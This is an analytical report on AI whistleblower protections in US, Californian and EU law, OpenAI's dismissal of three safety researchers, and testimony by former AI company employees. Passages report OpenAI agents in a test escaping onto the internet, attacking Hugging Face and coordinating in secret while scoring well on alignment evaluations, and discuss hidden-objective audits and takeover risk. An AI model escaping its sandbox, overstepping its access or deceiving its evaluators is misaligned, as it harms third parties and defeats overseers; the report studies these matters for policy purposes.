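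Reinstatement and back pay help someone who wants to keep working at the company, but they do little for a former employee. The bill forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", so a company that kept a critic out of a share sale might have to pay damages. It also prevents employers from using a contract to remove the rights it creates. But it doesn't mention equity, which departing OpenAI staff had stood to lose.

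The most detailed criticism of the bill comes from its supporters. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object to the words "failure to appropriately respond". They read them as requiring a whistleblower to show both that a danger existed and that the company dealt with it badly, which would let a company defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however superficial. They found no precedent for this requirement in federal whistleblower law, and they want Congress to delete it.

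Their criticism is fair but somewhat overstated, because the reasonable-belief standard applies to the whole definition. An employee would only need good grounds to think the company's response was inadequate. Still, an engineer who finds a flaw may never hear that another team is already fixing it, and a lawyer advising her would have to warn her about this.

Gitau and colleagues also point out that the bill leaves out many outside evaluators. A researcher at an independent testing organisation may see evidence that an AI company has reported its test results selectively. But she normally works for the testing organisation, so the bill wouldn't treat her as the AI company's employee or contractor. They propose covering anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

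In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The 2025 bill, S. 1792, already covers contractors and provides meaningful remedies, although Sayidali and colleagues describe both as improvements made by the amendment. The amendment's advantage is that Congress passes a defence bill every year but can ignore a separate whistleblower bill indefinitely.

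### California and the European Union

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires the developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It also bars them from punishing some of their employees for reporting a breach of SB 53 or a danger that results from a "catastrophic risk", and from using contracts to prevent such reports.

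SB 53 covers fewer people than S. 1792. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and its definition doesn't mention former employees or contractors. A safety researcher would qualify, but a pretraining engineer who noticed a problem might not. But the law does require large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported a problem monthly updates, and pass reports to directors and officers every quarter. These requirements give the signatories' second principle some legal force, though only inside the company.

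In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Since August 2026 it has also applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The directive covers only reports of legal breaches, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a danger can now be a breach.

The directive also contains the nearest legal equivalent of the fourth principle. It protects someone who goes public after reporting to the authorities and seeing no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She can go public immediately if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. If she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach, the company can't hold her liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement. However, the directive works through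 the national laws of the member states. A researcher in San Francisco could send a report to the European Commission, but would struggle to use European law to challenge a dismissal in California.

| | S. 1792 (not yet law) | SB 53 | EU directive and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, former workers, contractors and some others who learn of a breach through work |
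| Which disclosures | Federal violations, security lapses, and badly handled "substantial and specific" dangers | Dangers resulting from a catastrophic risk, and breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws |
| To whom | Federal authorities, Congress, regulators, and people in the company who can act | California's attorney general, federal authorities, and people in the company who can act | The company and public authorities; the public under certain conditions |
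| Remedy | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs | Court orders against retaliation, and legal fees for employees who win | Varies by country, but includes interim relief and compensation; the employer must justify its action |

### One warning under two tests

The federal and Californian tests are worded similarly. S. 1792 requires a "substantial and specific danger", and SB 53 requires a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. But under SB 53 the danger must result from a catastrophic risk, which Sayidali and colleagues summarise as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

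They suggest applying the law to OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. In a hypothetical case, an engineer at OpenAI notices early in July 2026 that the agents in a cybersecurity test can get out onto the internet. She tells her manager, who does nothing, so she writes to a senator and to California's attorney general.

She would have a good case under the federal test. Her warning is specific, because she can name the agents' test and explain how they could escape. Courts applying the federal test to government employees ask how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. The agents' test was already running, and their task involved breaking into computers. The company's lawyers might reply that an attack on another company's servers doesn't endanger *public* safety. She could answer that hundreds of agents loose on the internet might not stop at one company. Her manager's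 inaction would be her evidence that OpenAI had failed to respond appropriately.

Her position under SB 53 is weaker. The law lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control, among the events that can create a catastrophic risk, so the kind of danger fits. But she would also need reasonable cause to believe that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The real attack didn't come close to that. She could argue that a worse one was foreseeable, but that would be a prediction, and she might not find out whether it met the law's standard until after she had lost her job.

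She might do better under the other part of SB 53. If the test lacked controls that OpenAI had promised in its published safety framework, she could report that the company had broken the framework, which the law requires it to follow. Sayidali and colleagues leave this out when they say the law protects safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold. Even so, the federal standard is easier for an ordinary engineer to understand, since she doesn't have to compare her worry with a damage estimate or a company's compliance documents.

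The federal test wouldn't help everyone, though. The danger that competition between companies will eventually lead to disaster may be substantial, but it isn't specific, so Jacob Coxon's warning about the race to build more powerful AI would probably fail the test. The bill would most help people with detailed evidence about a particular system. It would protect them if they took that evidence to the government, but not if they published it.

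### The bill in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but his AI Whistleblower Protection Act went to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, chaired by Bill Cassidy. Grassley's office reported in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written to Cassidy in support of the bill.

In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Unanimous consent can get a bill through the Senate quickly, but any single senator can block it, as CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* explains in its coverage of a bill on energy costs. Grassley's attempt evidently failed, because Legal 500 described the whistleblower bill as still pending on 5 November, though it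 did not name anyone who had objected.

Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked a different AI bill that month. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he objected on 16 September to a proposal by John Kennedy of Louisiana to require an emergency off switch in advanced AI systems. Paul said Congress should understand the technology better before imposing such a broad requirement. That argument is much weaker against a bill that protects people who give Congress information.

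*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. On 1 December Congress had still not finished the defence bill, so it was unclear whether the whistleblower amendment would survive. S. 1792 itself will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. A member could reintroduce it. Half of its original sponsors were Democrats, so the new majority has no obvious partisan reason to oppose it.

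Federal legislation could also affect SB 53. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would set national safety rules for the most capable models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the office of Lori Trahan, who co-wrote it. If this included the whistleblower provisions, employees in California could lose protection they already have. By December Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only less strict state laws.

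### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three researchers around 1 October 2026. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that Tomek Korbak worked on safety, while Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on alignment, which means making models act as people intend. They had openly criticised the AI industry while working in it. On 10 September, Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

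Each of the three describes the dismissal differently. Korbak had been the technical contact for outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face attack. They came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous AI capabilities, and Redwood Research, and OpenAI had let them work in its offices for six days. He said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say which messages it meant or put anything in writing. In Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, he objects that "talking to METR" was his job.

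Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to ensure that advanced models can be monitored. He said that on his exit call OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According to the letter the three published, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

Wang's case had nothing obvious to do with outside researchers. She wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove her access. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Koch (2026) adds that Wang says she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes. Koch campaigns for whistleblower laws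 and Turner resigned from Google DeepMind in protest, so they aren't neutral, but they are relaying Wang's own account, which OpenAI could contradict.

OpenAI has not published its evidence that the three mishandled sensitive information. After they published their letter, it said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It also said it would stay "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, which suggests it didn't consider these to be good-faith mistakes. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI also said all three broke its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

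The three researchers would have struggled to use any of the American protections. S. 1792 was not law. The signatories of the 2024 letter had asked for a right to take concerns to an independent organisation with relevant expertise, but neither the bill nor SB 53 lists organisations such as METR among the recipients of a protected report. Neither text protects a post on X about the chance of extinction.

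Internal warnings, by contrast, could be protected. As safety and alignment researchers, the three probably count as covered employees under SB 53, and the federal bill would cover them too. If one of them had told a manager about a specific danger that met the legal test, and that report had contributed to the dismissal, they could have a claim. But in public they have mostly described cooperating with outsiders and being outspoken in general, and it isn't clear that any of them made such a report.

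OpenAI has been in similar disputes before. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom it dismissed in 2024 for alleged leaking, said he had shared a safety planning document with three outside researchers after removing sensitive material. In January 2026, the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and not for her objections. These cases make the three researchers' account somewhat more believable, but they don't prove it, because a company that employs many outspoken safety researchers will sometimes dismiss one for an ordinary reason.

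Some of the facts would be easy to check. Email logs and IT requests should show whether Wang asked for her access to be removed, what she opened and how soon she reported it. Korbak's messages to METR would show what he shared, and OpenAI's instructions to him would show whether he had permission. Balesni's documents could be compared with the originals. The disappearing messages to Ryan Greenblatt may not be recoverable.

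But even proof that the three broke the rules wouldn't establish why OpenAI dismissed them. They could have mishandled information, and OpenAI could also have treated them more harshly because they were critics. To find out, an investigator would need to know when the company began looking into them, who decided to dismiss them, and what happened to other employees who broke the same rules. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, though the three could give it permission to publish their files. Otherwise, this evidence will probably come out only if a court or a congressional committee orders the company to produce it.

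## What former employees told lawmakers and courts, and which claims needed inside access

Former employees rarely separate what they saw at work from what they have read or expect to happen. In a short statement to a Senate subcommittee, William Saunders described a security weakness that he could only have known about from working at OpenAI. He also summarised a safety report that anyone could download and estimated how soon AGI might arrive, neither of which required inside access.

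### Four kinds of claim

It helps to sort former employees' statements by whether a well-informed outsider could have made them on the same day. Those an outsider could not have made are inside facts, which a person knows only from working at the company, such as how its access controls worked.

A staff belief is a former employee's report of what colleagues think. It also needs inside access, because outsiders can't easily find out what colleagues think, but it is mainly evidence about those colleagues. A legislator who hears that most researchers at a company expect AGI within five years learns more about how the company is likely to behave than about when AGI will arrive.

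A public reading is an interpretation of documents anyone can get. A former employee may understand a company's safety report better than a journalist because she knows how people there write such reports and what they tend to leave out, but someone who doubts her interpretation can check it against the same report.

A judgement is a prediction or a general opinion about the future. Someone who has spent years inside a company may make better judgements, but no document, public or private, could prove them when they were made.

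The table sorts the main claims from a US Senate hearing in September 2024 and a New York City Council hearing in October 2026.

| Claim | Who made it | Kind | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 | Saunders, 2024 | Inside fact | No public check |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team struggled to get resources | Saunders, 2024 | Inside fact | The team's former head had said much the same, and press reports supported it |
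| OpenAI set launch dates first and fitted safety work around them | Saunders, 2024 | Inside fact | Press reports about one launch supported it; OpenAI denied cutting corners |
| Microsoft gave users in India GPT-4 without the safety board's approval | Toner, 2024, and Kokotajlo before her | Inside fact | Microsoft denied it, then confirmed it |
| Many people at the companies think AGI may come soon and could cause extinction | Toner, 2024 | Staff belief | Some staff have since said so publicly; nobody knows what share agree |
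| OpenAI's o1 model could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat | Saunders, 2024 | Public reading | OpenAI's own report confirms it |
| AGI could arrive in "as little as three years" | Saunders, 2024 | Judgement | Still open |
| People no longer check AI-written code carefully | Coxon, 2026 | Inside fact | No public check |
| OpenAI took days to find out that its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Kokotajlo, 2026 | Public reading | OpenAI's own report confirms it |
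| Google DeepMind's policy staff never finished evaluating a proposal to limit military use | Turner, 2026 | Inside fact | Google gave a general reply that doesn't address it |
| Humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI | Coxon, 2026 | Judgement | Nobody can check it yet |

Companies have clearly confirmed only one of the six inside facts in the table. They hold most of the documents that would settle the other five and have little reason to publish them.

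The confirmed claim concerns the deployment safety board that OpenAI and Microsoft ran together. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 on users in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but after the article was published it looked again and confirmed that they had, and that the board hadn't reviewed them beforehand. Kokotajlo worked on policy and said he had been told about the missing approval, so even this claim was second-hand. But it was specific, and Microsoft had its own records of the tests.

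### The Senate hearing

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the hearing on 17 September 2024, with Josh Hawley as the senior Republican. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024), Hawley contrasted the four witnesses with the executives who had testified earlier, saying the executives "always seem to have a very significant financial interest" in what they say. Blumenthal said, not quite accurately, that all four witnesses had left AI companies over concerns about safety. Helen Toner had been a board member, not an employee, and Google had dismissed Margaret Mitchell in 2021, saying she had broken its security policies.

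Saunders's claim about the theft of GPT-4 was the most serious inside claim of the day, but he didn't say when the weaknesses existed, how they worked or whether OpenAI had fixed them, and no senator asked. He said later that security had suffered because OpenAI had a goal called "maintaining research velocity" and was reluctant to adopt more secure systems that would slow its researchers down. An investigator could use this explanation to look for security proposals that the company turned down because they would slow research.

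Saunders's evidence about the Superalignment team has more support. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and publicly promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Saunders testified that the team no longer existed, and that its leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed". Blumenthal read a resignation statement by Jan Leike, who had led the team, and asked the witnesses whether they agreed with it. Leike had written that OpenAI should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generation of models.

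Saunders agreed, but Leike had been his manager, so their views were not entirely independent. Fortune had reported in May 2024, citing several people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised computing power. Saunders could speak from experience about the shortage up to February 2024. OpenAI disbanded the team in May, three months after he left, so he must have learned about that from former colleagues or the news.

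He also said that OpenAI often promised customers a release date and then decided how much safety work to do in the time left, "subject to office politics". The Washington Post had reported in July 2024 that OpenAI squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

Saunders's remarks about o1 didn't depend on his time at OpenAI. The company released o1 on 12 September, seven months after he resigned and five days before the hearing. He told the senators that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. This closely follows the wording of the public safety report OpenAI released with o1, which rated the risk as "medium".

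Outsiders can easily check claims about published results, and one of Saunders's was incomplete. He said that OpenAI's new system had gone from failing to qualify for a prestigious international computer science competition, evidently the International Olympiad in Informatics, to winning a gold medal, and that it had beaten his own result as a teenager. OpenAI had published two results for a version of o1 that it had trained further on programming. Under limits like those for human contestants, with 50 submissions per problem, the model ranked at about the 49th percentile. It passed the gold-medal score only when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem. This was still a large improvement, but Saunders's description would have made it sound more impressive to a senator than it was.

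Saunders's prepared statement on AGI differed in tone from his answers. The statement said it was plausible that someone could build AGI in as little as three years. When Blumenthal invited predictions at the end of the hearing, Saunders said he had put the chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years at 10% or more, but that it would probably take longer. A 10% chance of catastrophe would justify a good deal of precaution, but it is a much weaker prediction than "AGI in three years", which is how a listener might have remembered the prepared statement. Saunders also said that many people inside OpenAI talked in similar terms, so the senators learned that his view wasn't unusual there, but they couldn't tell from this whether it was right.

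#### What Toner could and couldn't say

Toner spent most of her opening statement on what company staff believe. She repeated her written point that people at the companies take AGI seriously, and added that many of them believe succeeding in building it would be extremely disruptive at a minimum and could at worst lead to human extinction. She was passing on what researchers and executives had told her over several years. She also said that people at more than one company had asked for outside rules they could point to when under market pressure to hurry.

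The senators wanted inside facts from her as well. Blumenthal asked what lay behind her written remark about fragile guardrails, acknowledging limits on what she could discuss. She gave two examples, the launch in India and the rushed release of GPT-4o. Newspapers had already reported both, and the GPT-4o release came six months after she left the board.

Hawley asked Toner to elaborate on her earlier statement that Sam Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She said she would answer as far as she could without breaching confidentiality, and returned to the subject of India. Hawley then read out Altman's own testimony to the subcommittee that OpenAI tests its systems extensively and brings in outside experts before a release, and asked if it was accurate. Toner said one could accurately describe the company's activities that way, and that the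 real question was "how much is enough?"

The answer was careful and probably fair. It also meant that the witness who had seen OpenAI from the most senior position had disclosed almost nothing that a diligent newspaper reader didn't know. Her contribution was to tell the senators which published stories mattered and to decline an easy chance to call Altman a liar.

#### Mitchell and Harris

Mitchell, formerly of Google, and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, said little about AGI. Their most useful evidence was about careers. Mitchell said that people who work on safety and ethics get promoted more slowly because nobody can prove that a bad headline would have appeared without their work. They therefore seldom become the leaders who set a company's norms, and are "usually left out of the room" when it makes important technical decisions.

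Harris told a similar story. Early in his time at Facebook, an acquaintance said that he never joined teams like Harris's because you could never show impact in a performance review. Harris had also heard of managers asking people to show that their work had led to fewer public relations emergencies. These are anecdotes, but they come from two people at different companies who described the same incentive. Companies seldom describe such incentives in published reports.

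He also repeated a joke that he said staff tell at two or more of the largest technology companies. In the joke, regulators are a bear chasing the companies, and the bear eats the slowest, so a company only needs to do slightly better on safety than the worst one. The joke reflects a belief among staff, which would be rather damaging if executives share it.

When Blumenthal asked whether safety teams had shrunk across the industry, Harris cited a report by the advocacy group Free Press, which any senator could have obtained. He volunteered that TikTok was an exception and had been hiring people other companies had let go.

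The four witnesses all had inside access but didn't share a view of AGI, though they all supported whistleblower protection and more disclosure by companies. Mitchell said she didn't know what human-level intelligence would mean in an AI system, and that pursuing AGI might be "inherently problematic". She preferred that developers build systems for particular tasks, which they could test more rigorously. Harris thought the date of AGI might not matter much to the senators, because people who worried about extinction and people who worried about election deepfakes wanted largely the same laws.

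#### What the senators asked

Only Blumenthal and Hawley asked much about what had happened inside the companies. Dick Durbin asked whether the government could hire enough expertise to regulate AI. John Kennedy pressed Harris to explain how licensing would work and whether companies should have to tell people they are dealing with a machine. Amy Klobuchar asked about deepfakes and payment for journalists, and Marsha Blackburn asked about Meta's use of personal data.

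Alex Padilla asked Toner and Mitchell what they thought of a new agreement under which OpenAI and Anthropic would share models with the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. Toner said she hadn't seen the details, and Mitchell said much the same. Both gave sensible general answers that an academic might also have given. For much of the afternoon, the senators used the witnesses as policy advisers and asked little about what they had seen inside the companies.

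### The New York City Council hearing

Two years later, on 5 October 2026, all 51 members of the New York City Council held a hearing on ten AI bills. Stan reports that it was the first full-council hearing since 2022. The former employees who testified were Jacob Coxon, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner.

#### Coxon

Coxon had left Anthropic only a month before, so he had the most recent knowledge of the three. His remark about AI-written code, his main inside fact, had two parts. The first was that AI writes most of the code, which Anthropic had already published about itself. Its June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* said that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May.

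The second part, that people no longer check the code carefully, is new and more worrying, because a mistake or deliberate flaw in unread code could end up in the systems that train and monitor the next model. It is also vague, since "not that carefully" could mean that engineers skim routine changes or that nobody reads the code that restricts what AI agents can access. A company could settle the question by checking in its own records what share of AI-written changes a person reads before they take effect and how often reviewers reject them. Coxon had worked at two companies but spoke about the industry, so he may have been generalizing from his own experience.

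Gioino adds that Coxon described his last work at Anthropic as an effort to "automate" himself, and said that AI could nearly do it. This account was also first-hand. His best-known statement, that humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI, was a judgement. He was also giving a judgement when he said, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*, that a proposed "kill switch" for rogue AI systems might help in the short term but wouldn't keep people safe in the long run.

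#### Kokotajlo on detecting misalignment

Kokotajlo had left OpenAI two and a half years earlier. He argued that the companies are bad at noticing when an AI system has goals its developers didn't intend (misalignment), and that they will soon get much worse at it.

Kokotajlo argued that because developers train these systems instead of designing them part by part, nobody can look up a model's goals in a blueprint. Developers have to infer the goals from behaviour, which he said made the field "more like psychology than engineering". A model that behaves well in a test may have the right goals, or it may only have learned how to do well in tests. If developers can't tell which, they may fix the behaviour they can see, conclude that they have solved the problem, and find out later that they only applied "duct tape".

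As evidence, he cited the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. He said they had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations" but coordinated in secret. He also said OpenAI took days to find out, which matches the company's own account. OpenAI dates the attack to 11–13 July and says it discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

Kokotajlo based his judgement on a public reading, and neither required inside access. The incident shows that a model can score well on tests and still behave dangerously, but one failure can't show how often that happens. There is also some evidence on the other side. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or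 training data, did not. Kokotajlo could reply that the result overstates the companies' ability to detect such problems, because the teams knew they were looking for something wrong and the model was much weaker than those of late 2026. Still, the experiment suggests that detection depends heavily on investigators' access, and the companies have nearly full access to their own models.

#### Turner's attempt to stop the Pentagon contract

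Most of Turner's evidence was about events he had taken part in. Early in 2026, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let the military use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because it wanted to keep its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In his essay, Turner writes that senior managers at Google kept assuring him the company's leaders wouldn't sign such a deal. He didn't believe them and circulated a memo explaining why.

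Turner also tried to recruit people with more influence. About 250 employees signed his petition to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but Turner doesn't think Dean used his full influence over Google's own contract.

Turner's 25-page proposal, meant as a counteroffer, would have ruled out untargeted profiling of people and AI targeting without human control, while allowing uses such as missile defence. A seven-member body would have reviewed contracts and could have delayed a deal by ten days at most. Google's cloud business, which sells to the government, would have held two of the seats. If Google overrode the body's advice, it would have had to tell its AI staff in a yearly report.

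On 1 April Turner sent a message about the proposal directly to Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind. According to the essay, Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner sent it to them and heard nothing. After a reminder, one of them referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. He went back to the senior staff and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. They read the message and didn't reply. At the end of April, he learned that Google had signed.

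Turner gave the council a shorter and firmer account than the one in his essay. Gioino reports that he named the two men as Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter and said they "never finished evaluating it". In the essay, Turner wrote that he still didn't know what had happened and that there might have been a legitimate complication he was unaware of. He knows that Dafoe and Larter didn't answer him, but he has inferred that they didn't finish. They could have completed their evaluation, advised Hassabis against the proposal and not told Turner. Stan reports that senior staff "were still reviewing" the proposal when Google signed, which reflects better on Google than Turner's statement in the essay that the proposal had been left unattended.

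He also told the council that the contract came "with no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying". Turner was not involved in the negotiations, so he was relying on public information. *The Free Press Journal's 'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* reports that the contract says the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, but also that Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions about how to use it. Turner mentions this language in the essay and dismisses it as non-binding. The phrase "no enforceable restrictions" would have been more accurate and nearly as damning.

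He criticised the terms while still at Google. Fortune (2026) quotes an X post in which he said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. The magazine also reports that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms.

Google has not publicly disputed the details. According to Antena 3's Romanian-language report *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*, a spokesperson told Business Insider that the company had been receptive to Turner's ideas. That is compatible with his account, because the junior staff did seem receptive. In May Google had said it still agreed that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it didn't say that the contract guaranteed this.

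Turner warns readers that they can't verify his characterisations and should "weight them accordingly", and says he left out private material that would have supported his case. His messages to Hassabis and the policy staff should still exist on Google's systems, so the company could correct him if he were badly wrong about them. That gives some reason to believe his account of the sequence of events, but less reason to believe what he says about other people's motives.

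#### The company representatives

Four current company representatives testified at the same hearing. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026) reports that they were under oath. Logan Graham leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities. The other three worked on policy: Morgan Dwyer at OpenAI, Alice Friend at Google and Shane Cahill at Meta.

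Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked each of them to quantify the risk of a worst-case catastrophe. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that Dwyer said she didn't know, and didn't think it mattered whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer "flippant at best". None of the four gave a number, and Menin concluded that no company there could quantify the risk.

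The former employees had been much more forthcoming. Coxon put the chance of losing control above a half, and Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Both figures were personal judgements, and they differ partly because nobody has measured the risk. No test inside a frontier AI company produces a probability of human extinction, so the companies were not hiding such a figure, though a council member might have thought they were.

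The companies' silence still shows what a representative will avoid saying on an employer's behalf. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", so a senior person at a company can give a number if he chooses to. But a policy official who gave one under oath would probably see it quoted in lawsuits.

Menin also gave Dwyer's reply too little credit. Dwyer went on to say that OpenAI shouldn't train a model unless it could make "an extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control. A council member could have used that standard to get a more useful answer than a percentage, by asking whether OpenAI had made such a case for the model it began training on 28 August and who had reviewed it.

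Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that when someone asked Dwyer about the safety researchers OpenAI had just dismissed, she told the council she hadn't been involved and didn't know whether they had been dismissed for sharing information. She added that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation. A company chooses whom it sends to a hearing, so it can send someone who wasn't involved in a decision and can truthfully say she doesn't know the reason for it. Former employees may have the same gaps in their knowledge, but their old employer didn't choose them to testify.

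### Letters and court filings

A witness at a hearing has a few minutes and has to answer whatever questions are asked. Former employees have also made their claims in writing, where they could choose and cite their evidence.

#### The letter on SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models in California to publish safety plans, protected employees who reported serious dangers to the state's attorney general, and made companies liable in some cases of severe harm. On 23 August 2024, Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote to the governor and legislative leaders that they were "disappointed but not surprised" by OpenAI's opposition to the bill (*Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*, 2024).

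They listed reasons not to trust OpenAI's promises, including the exit agreements, the launch of GPT-4 in India, threatening messages that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had sent to users, a security breach, and the departure of prominent safety researchers. The two men had learned some of this at work, but by late August newspapers had reported nearly all of it. Kokotajlo had been the source for the India story, so the letter didn't independently confirm it. They also claimed that OpenAI had fired a colleague, evidently Leopold Aschenbrenner, partly for raising security concerns. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

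Their best argument needed no inside access. They pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, and that the bill's requirements largely matched commitments OpenAI had already made voluntarily to the White House and at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They asked, in effect, why a company that meant to keep those commitments would object to a law that made it prove it had. OpenAI replied that they had mischaracterised its position, and said it wanted the federal government to set the rules. A company can sincerely make a voluntary promise and still oppose a statute that lets it be sued for breaking it, because a court might read the promise differently. But legislators could compare the bill with the commitments themselves, without trusting either side.

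The legislature passed the bill a few days later. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting mainly that it singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky ways. In his veto message, he didn't address what the two men had said about OpenAI.

#### The brief in Musk's lawsuit

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge for permission to file an amicus brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which sought to stop OpenAI from turning away from its nonprofit origins. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, reports that Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the request for them. The twelve included Saunders, Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and Steven Adler.

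Inside access mattered here because the twelve described what OpenAI's leaders had told their own staff. They said the company had used the nonprofit's control to recruit people who might otherwise have gone elsewhere. They also said that at a staff meeting in late 2020, Altman had called the nonprofit's oversight "paramount" to putting safety and public benefit ahead of short-term profit. If they were right, OpenAI had made a promise to its employees as well as to its donors.

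A judge can reject an amicus brief or give it no weight. Signing one doesn't make someone a witness, so nobody cross-examines the signers about their memory of a meeting more than four years earlier.

Ilya Sutskever's evidence in the same case shows that cross-examination can reveal what a senator could not learn from a five-minute statement. Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, after sending the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing him of a consistent pattern of lying. Lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025, before the trial. He said that much of his material had come from Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, and conceded that he hadn't checked some of the allegations with the people they concerned. Part of what he told his fellow directors was therefore second-hand, even though he had worked at the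 top of the company and sat on its board.

#### "Not For Private Gain"

On 23 April 2025, less than two weeks after the twelve approached the judge, more than 30 people published an open letter, "Not For Private Gain". It was addressed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to approve OpenAI's plan to restructure. Nine signatories had worked at OpenAI, and five of those nine had also joined the court brief. Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Margaret Mitchell also signed the letter.

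They argued that the plan would remove the nonprofit's control over how OpenAI develops AGI, and so break the special duty the company owed to the public under its certificate of incorporation. They said it would also take away much of the attorneys general's power to protect the public, which came from their authority over charities. They asked the two attorneys general to halt the restructuring, demand more information from OpenAI and make sure the nonprofit stayed in charge.

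The letter relied almost entirely on public information. A charity lawyer could have written it without meeting anyone from OpenAI. The former employees mainly lent it credibility, because they could say they had joined a nonprofit-controlled company and taken its purpose seriously.

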